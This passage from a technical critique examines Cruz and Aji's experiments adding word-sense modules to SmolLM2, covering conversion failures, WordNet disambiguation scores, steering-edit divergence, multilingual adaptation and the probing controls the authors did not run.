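The damage also appeared in models whose original layers were frozen, which Cruz and Aji consider especially strong evidence. If the damage came from training overwriting what those layers had learned, freezing them should have prevented it, so they conclude that the output architecture is the cause, not the training procedure.

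Freezing rules out overwriting as the only cause, but too little training could still be one. To complete "The capital of France is", the original model can use information from any of its layers. In the converted model, some sense vector of "France" or another word in the text has to favour "Paris", and the sense network has to learn this for every such fact. The frozen conversion with 32 senses took about 127 GPU-hours, almost the same as the later module. That module trained on 10.5 billion tokens, so the conversion probably processed about as much text. Hewitt and colleagues trained their Backpacks on 52 billion tokens and found that these models converged more slowly than transformers.

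The converted models also seem to differ in their number of senses. Cruz and Aji report the average cosine $\bar c$ between sense vectors, to check that they haven't all become the same. For $K$ vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)\bar c$. This can't be negative, so

$$\bar c \ \ge\ -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With 32 senses, the average can't fall below −0.032. The distilled model without freezing averages −0.128, which is possible only with eight or fewer senses, and the model with continued training averages −0.083, which requires 13 or fewer. If the distilled model had eight, then the rise in perplexity from 196 to 826 came from freezing the original layers, so letting them adapt helps a great deal. A conversion with 32 senses and trainable layers might then have done considerably better than any model in the table.

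### What the rank of the hidden states shows

Cruz and Aji explain the failure geometrically. They write the converted model's output at position $q$ as

$$h_q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{q,k}\, v_{q,k}, \qquad \alpha_{q,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{q,k} = 1$$

and argue that this forces all the information for the prediction through a space spanned by at most $K$ vectors. To see how large a space the original model uses, they collected 10,000 of its final hidden states, each with 960 entries, and computed the directions in which these states vary most. The top 8 directions hold 71.2% of the variance, the top 32 hold 84.9% and the top 64 hold 88.3%. It takes 287 directions to reach 95% and 697 to reach 99%. On this account, 32 sense vectors are far too few.

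The argument compares the 287 directions in which hidden states vary over thousands of texts with the output of a Backpack, which has to produce only one vector at a time, from sense vectors that change with the text. These are different things. If three texts require outputs along three different axes, the outputs together span three dimensions, but one sense vector per text is enough if it points along the right axis. Cruz and Aji concede that their argument is not a formal impossibility result, because the sense vectors depend on the input and could in principle span a larger space.

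Cruz and Aji's formula also uses different weights from the original Backpack. Its weights sum to one over the senses, while those in Hewitt and colleagues' model sum to one over the words of the text, separately for each sense number. After 30 words, a Backpack with 32 senses is therefore adding 960 vectors with a total weight of 32. SmolLM2's hidden states have 960 entries, so in principle that many vectors could span the whole space. The restriction comes from the positive weights, which, as Skianis and colleagues showed, keep the weighted sum for each sense number within its own convex hull. Cruz and Aji's formula has a single hull of $K$ vectors.

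It is unclear how much this matters for the conversions. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Cruz, Adelani and Aji, also describes the weights as a distribution over senses, though it adds "(and positions)". The module that Cruz and Aji later added to SmolLM2 follows the original rule. Either the converted models followed the formula and were not Backpacks as Hewitt and colleagues define them, or they followed the original rule and the formula doesn't describe them.

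Backpacks trained from scratch are the best evidence against the rank explanation. Hewitt and colleagues' main model, with 16 senses per word, predicted OpenWebText as well as the transformer inside it would have done alone. Their model with one sense per word is even clearer evidence. If the number of senses limited the outputs to a space of that many dimensions, this model's outputs would all lie on one line. It could then rank the vocabulary in only two ways whatever the text, one the reverse of the other, and could not reach the perplexity of 38.6 that Hewitt and colleagues measured. Size doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, since Skianis and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter Backpack that came within 2.5 points of an equally large transformer.

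In the frozen conversions, going from 8 to 32 senses lowered perplexity from 826 to 237. But this fits any explanation in which the sense vectors have too little capacity, including one in which they need more training. One could test the rank explanation directly by projecting the original model's final hidden states onto their top 32 directions and measuring the resulting perplexity. Variance alone can't predict the result, because a direction with little variance may still have a large effect on the logits.

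The failed conversions are some evidence against the strong claim that SmolLM2's final hidden states were already positively weighted sums of fixed vectors for the words in the text. If they had been, training a sense network and a set of weights should have come close to recovering those sums. The failure is little evidence about whether earlier layers contain fixed vectors, because later layers could transform such vectors in ways that no weighted sum can reproduce.

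### Adding senses beside the original path

Cruz and Aji's second method, ACROS, keeps SmolLM2's own prediction and adds a sense mixture to it. The final hidden state $h_i$ becomes

$$h_i + g \sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{32}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

before it reaches the output matrix. A new sense network computes the vectors $C(x_j)_\ell$ from SmolLM2's input embeddings. A new linear map turns the hidden states into queries and keys, which determine the weights $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ as in a Backpack. The gate $g$ is a single number for the whole model. Only these new parts change during training. They have 131 million parameters, compared with 362 million in SmolLM2.

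The gate starts at zero, so at first the model is identical to SmolLM2. Training then minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}} + 2\,\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}} + 0.005\,\mathcal L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the original SmolLM2, with both models' logits divided by 2 to make the probabilities more even. The third is the average squared cosine between different sense vectors of the same token, and minimizing it pushes those vectors towards right angles to each other.

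After training, perplexity is 25.09, compared with 25.1 for the original, and factual recall is 31.75% instead of 31.55%. Cruz and Aji present this as the advantage of adding senses instead of replacing the hidden state. It is useful for anyone who wants to keep the model's abilities, but it isn't surprising, because a gate of zero would have preserved SmolLM2 exactly and the second loss term penalizes any departure from it.

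The trained gate is −0.051, and Cruz and Aji estimate that the sense path contributes about 1.7%. Because the gate is negative, the model subtracts the mixture, so a sense vector lowers the logits of words whose output embeddings have a positive dot product with it. Multiplying a sense vector by the output matrix, as one does with a Backpack, therefore gives scores with the wrong sign.

Some of the induced senses look sensible. For "article", one sense vector is close to "articles" and "published", another to "news" and "newspaper", and a third to "ruling" and "judiciary". Like a Backpack's senses, these divide the word partly by the kind of text it appears in. But across many words, the induced senses match human judgements less well than a Backpack's do. Their best correlation on WordSim-353 is 0.487, while sense 12 of Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack reached 0.749 and the input embeddings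 of their 124-million-parameter transformer reached 0.681. Those models had different training data and tokenizers, so the comparison is rough. Still, the induced senses may represent relatedness less well than the embeddings they are computed from. Scoring SmolLM2's input embeddings would settle this, but Cruz and Aji don't report that score.

### Choosing the right WordNet sense

The main test of whether the senses track meaning uses 7,253 words in sentences, each labelled with its correct WordNet sense. ACROS represents a word in context by 32 numbers, one activation per sense. It does the same for each candidate definition, written as a short prompt such as "bank: a financial institution", and picks the definition whose numbers have the highest cosine similarity to the word's. This requires no training on labelled senses. Because ACROS answers every item, its F1 score equals the percentage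 of correct answers.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BEM, trained on labelled examples | 79.0 |
| Always the first sense in WordNet | 65.2 |
| ACROS, 32 senses | 64.95 |
| ACROS, 8 senses | 64.91 |
| SmolLM2's own hidden states | 63.75 |
| SmolLM2, probability of each definition | 56.24 |

ACROS does much better than asking SmolLM2 which definition is most probable, but the same matching procedure works nearly as well with the original hidden states. The difference is statistically reliable but only 1.2 points, or about 87 of the 7,253 words. Cruz and Aji accept that the meaning was already in the model and say that ACROS offers "a cleaner way to access it".

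The result therefore mostly supports the hidden-state claim. The activations depend on weights that ACROS computes from SmolLM2's hidden states, so they can distinguish two uses of "bank" only because the hidden states do. It is less clear whether ACROS's small advantage comes from dividing words into senses. If each sense vector captured a different meaning, 32 of them should do better than eight, but the scores are almost identical. It would be useful to compare ACROS with a random projection of the hidden states to 32 numbers, and to try other layers, because the layer that best separates meanings differs between models.

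Neither version of ACROS beats the rule of always choosing WordNet's first sense regardless of the sentence. An overall score close to that rule's could come from real disambiguation that sometimes wrongly chooses the first sense and sometimes wrongly rejects it, or from a program that chooses the first sense most of the time. A separate score for words whose correct sense is not the first would help distinguish these cases, because the rule always gets those words wrong.

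### Whether the steering is cleaner

Cruz and Aji also tested whether strengthening one sense of a word makes its synonyms more likely. They used 5,161 cases from CoInCo, a collection of substitutes that people suggested for words in sentences. For each case, they prompted the model with the sentence and a request for a substitute. They then multiplied one sense vector's contribution by 1.2 and measured the change in the log of the human substitutes' total probability, giving more weight to substitutes that more people suggested.

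Choosing the best sense for each case with access to the human answers raised the probability in 100% of cases. A randomly chosen sense raised it in 50.6% of cases. If 32 senses each had an even and independent chance of helping, the chance that none would help is about one in four billion, so even 32 arbitrary vectors would give a success rate near 100%.

A more realistic method chose the sense using the model's own most likely answers instead of the human substitutes, and succeeded 89.8% of the time. Choosing senses by the size of their contribution worked only about half the time, so the direction of the vector matters. But the model's top answers often overlap with the human substitutes, and an edit at the output can favour those answers without representing any meaning of the word. The same selection method should also be run on 32 random vectors of the same length.

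The effects are very small. With the best sense, the log probability rises by 0.0016 on average, which would raise a total probability of 10% to about 10.016%. Cruz and Aji chose a gentle edit to disturb the rest of the distribution as little as possible.

Their strongest claim is that sense edits are more surgical than edits to ordinary hidden states. For comparison, they searched for the single entry of SmolLM2's hidden state that most increased the substitutes' probability when changed by no more than the size of the sense edit. Changing that entry had about 6.2 times the sense edit's effect on the substitutes, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was about 31 times as large.

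These two numbers don't show that. If an edit changes the logit of word $w$ by $t\,d_w$, then for small $t$

$$\text{rise in log probability of the substitutes} \approx a\,t, \qquad \text{divergence} \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\operatorname{Var}(d)$$

where $a$ is a constant and the variance weights each word by its original probability. Halving an edit therefore halves its benefit but divides its divergence by four. An edit that has 6.2 times the benefit should have about $6.2^2$, or 39, times the divergence if it is equally clean. The measured factor of 31 is smaller.

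| Edit | Rise in log probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best ACROS sense | 0.00164 | $5.7\times10^{-7}$ |
| Best hidden-state entry | 0.01024 | $1.8\times10^{-5}$ |
| Hidden-state edit scaled down to equal effect (calculated) | 0.00164 | $4.6\times10^{-7}$ |

The last row is calculated from the published averages, not measured by Cruz and Aji, and assumes that every hidden-state edit shrinks by the same factor. Matching the effects case by case could give a different answer, but the averages offer no evidence that sense edits are cleaner at equal strength.

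Their detailed example, the word "charge", shows the same pattern. The hidden-state edit raises the log probability of substitutes such as "expense" and "fee" by 7.1 times as much as the sense edit, with 45 times the divergence. That is slightly less than the roughly 50 times expected if divergence grows with the square of the increase. The hidden-state search had more options, since it could raise or lower any of 960 entries, while the sense search had only 32 senses. That may explain its efficiency, but it also means that a shorter list of directions is not automatically better.

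A sense edit may still be more convenient, because each sense has an index and belongs to a particular word. Someone can inspect "sense 14 of article" in several texts, whereas a hidden-state entry has no such label. Cruz and Aji also make this argument, which doesn't depend on the divergence figures.

### Other models and other languages

The method also worked, with the same settings, on two models with different designs, Pythia-410M and OPT-350M. Perplexity fell slightly in both. Their WordNet scores were 64.99 and 64.46, and choosing senses by the model's own predictions succeeded in 81.3% and 85.4% of the steering cases. The method therefore doesn't depend on something peculiar to SmolLM2. This could be because all three models have a similar sense structure, or because a module of this kind can learn senses on top of almost any competent language model.

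A larger base model did not give better senses. With SmolLM2-1.7B, the best correlation on WordSim-353 fell from 0.487 to 0.328, and the WordNet score fell to 64.18. The gate shrank from −0.051 to −0.018. Increasing the diversity loss tenfold made the sense vectors more distinct but didn't restore either score. Cruz and Aji suspect that a better base model meets the training objective with less contribution from the sense path, which therefore gets a weaker training signal. This seems plausible, and it suggests that the quality of the induced senses depends on how much the module has to contribute as well as on what the base model contains. Each result comes from a single training run.

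Cruz and Aji also used the senses to adapt SmolLM2 to Indonesian, Estonian, Swahili and Turkish. They used SENSIA, a method that *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* introduced and applied to a Backpack. SENSIA trains the model on sentences paired with their translations. It makes the average sense mixtures of a sentence and its translation more similar to each other than to those of other sentences, and does the same for their final hidden states. It also trains the model to predict text in the new language.

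With ACROS, accuracy at matching sentences to their translations by their final hidden states rose from 0.9% before adaptation to 98.8% after it, and perplexity in the new languages fell to 7.94. But much of the improvement could come from ordinary training on the new language, because SENSIA freezes the sense vectors and the network that weights them during the last half of training while the transformer continues to learn. Cruz and Aji don't report training SmolLM2 on the same sentences without the module, which would show how much the module contributes.

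*Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* does make this kind of comparison. Across ten tests of reasoning and comprehension, the adapted Backpack scored on average 3.6 points higher than GPT-2 after ordinary training on the same data, and 2.3 points higher than a GPT-2 whose hidden states had been aligned across languages. But the scores are low. The Backpack reached 51% to 55% on XCOPA, where guessing gives 50%, and 28% to 31% on Belebele, where guessing gives 25%.

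In the Indonesian model, removing the sense part of the objective lowered the XCOPA score from 51.6% to 48.4% and raised perplexity from 10.6 to 13.6. Aligning senses therefore seems to help a Backpack learn another language, but this result doesn't show that SmolLM2 had senses to align before Cruz and Aji added them.

### Finding senses or training them in

When a trained module succeeds, the reason may be the model underneath or the module's own training. Probes raise the same problem, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. (John Hewitt later led the work on Backpacks.) They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs.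 A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing the tag for each word.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. Both probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the neural network predicts arbitrary tags almost as well, so we learn much less about ELMo from its success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends this comparison and says that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe has relied on the structure of interest.

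A weakness of control tasks is the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Hidden states that identify words very clearly, for instance, could make random tags easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang themselves present control tasks as a complement to running the same probe on a random representation.

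The sense network in ACROS could memorize what each token tends to predict. It has 129 million parameters and receives only a token's input embedding. To produce useful vectors for "bank", it only has to recognize the token and learn what tends to follow it from 10.5 billion tokens of training text. A control like Hewitt and Liang's would shuffle the embeddings before they enter the sense network, so that "bank" always arrives with the embedding of the same unrelated word. The network could still tell the words apart, but their embeddings would no longer reflect their meanings. If the resulting senses were equally good, their content must have come from training the sense network and not from SmolLM2's embeddings.

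Successful edits don't remove the problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of trained swap that Trinley and colleagues used for pronouns. Here the trained map links a network's hidden states to the variables of a particular algorithm, and the swap exchanges the value of one variable between two inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, under fairly mild assumptions there is a map that perfectly matches any given network to any given algorithm for a task the network solves.

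Experiments also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the algorithm tracked the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, randomly initialized Pythia models matched the algorithm in 100% of the swaps, even though they couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learned map will work on new inputs, but the experiments measured success on a separate test set.

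The theorem doesn't apply directly to ACROS because ACROS's maps are restricted. Its weights come from a linear map and a softmax, and its output is a sum. But ACROS edits are even less informative about the base model than Sutter and colleagues' swaps. Those swaps change a hidden state that later layers then process, while an ACROS edit adds a vector just before the output matrix. Any vector added there changes the logits by a predictable amount, whether or not SmolLM2 ever computes anything like it.

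The most important missing control is a randomly initialized base model. Cruz and Aji could keep the tokenizer, the training text and the new module but replace SmolLM2's trained layers and embeddings with random ones, using only the text loss so that no trained model acts as a teacher. The gate would probably open much wider, because the module would have to do nearly all the predicting. If the module's sense vectors still divided "article" into written works, news and law, those divisions could not have come from the base model. If the divisions appeared only with the trained base, that would be much better evidence that the module had drawn on something in SmolLM2.

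Training the module several times with different random seeds would also help, as it would for Backpacks. If the module divided "article" into different senses in each run, those divisions would come from its training. The OV-map senses of Skianis and colleagues avoid this uncertainty because they need no training, but they matched human ratings less well than learned senses did.

Good results on all these controls would not settle whether SmolLM2 uses the senses. Setting the gate to zero removes the module, and SmolLM2 keeps all its original abilities, so the module's vectors are at best copies of something the model computes elsewhere. To find the original, one could switch the module off and look for a layer that writes vectors close to the module's senses of "bank" whenever it processes that word, whatever text comes before it. The next step would be to remove those vectors and check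 whether the predictions after "bank" change as expected from the corresponding senses.
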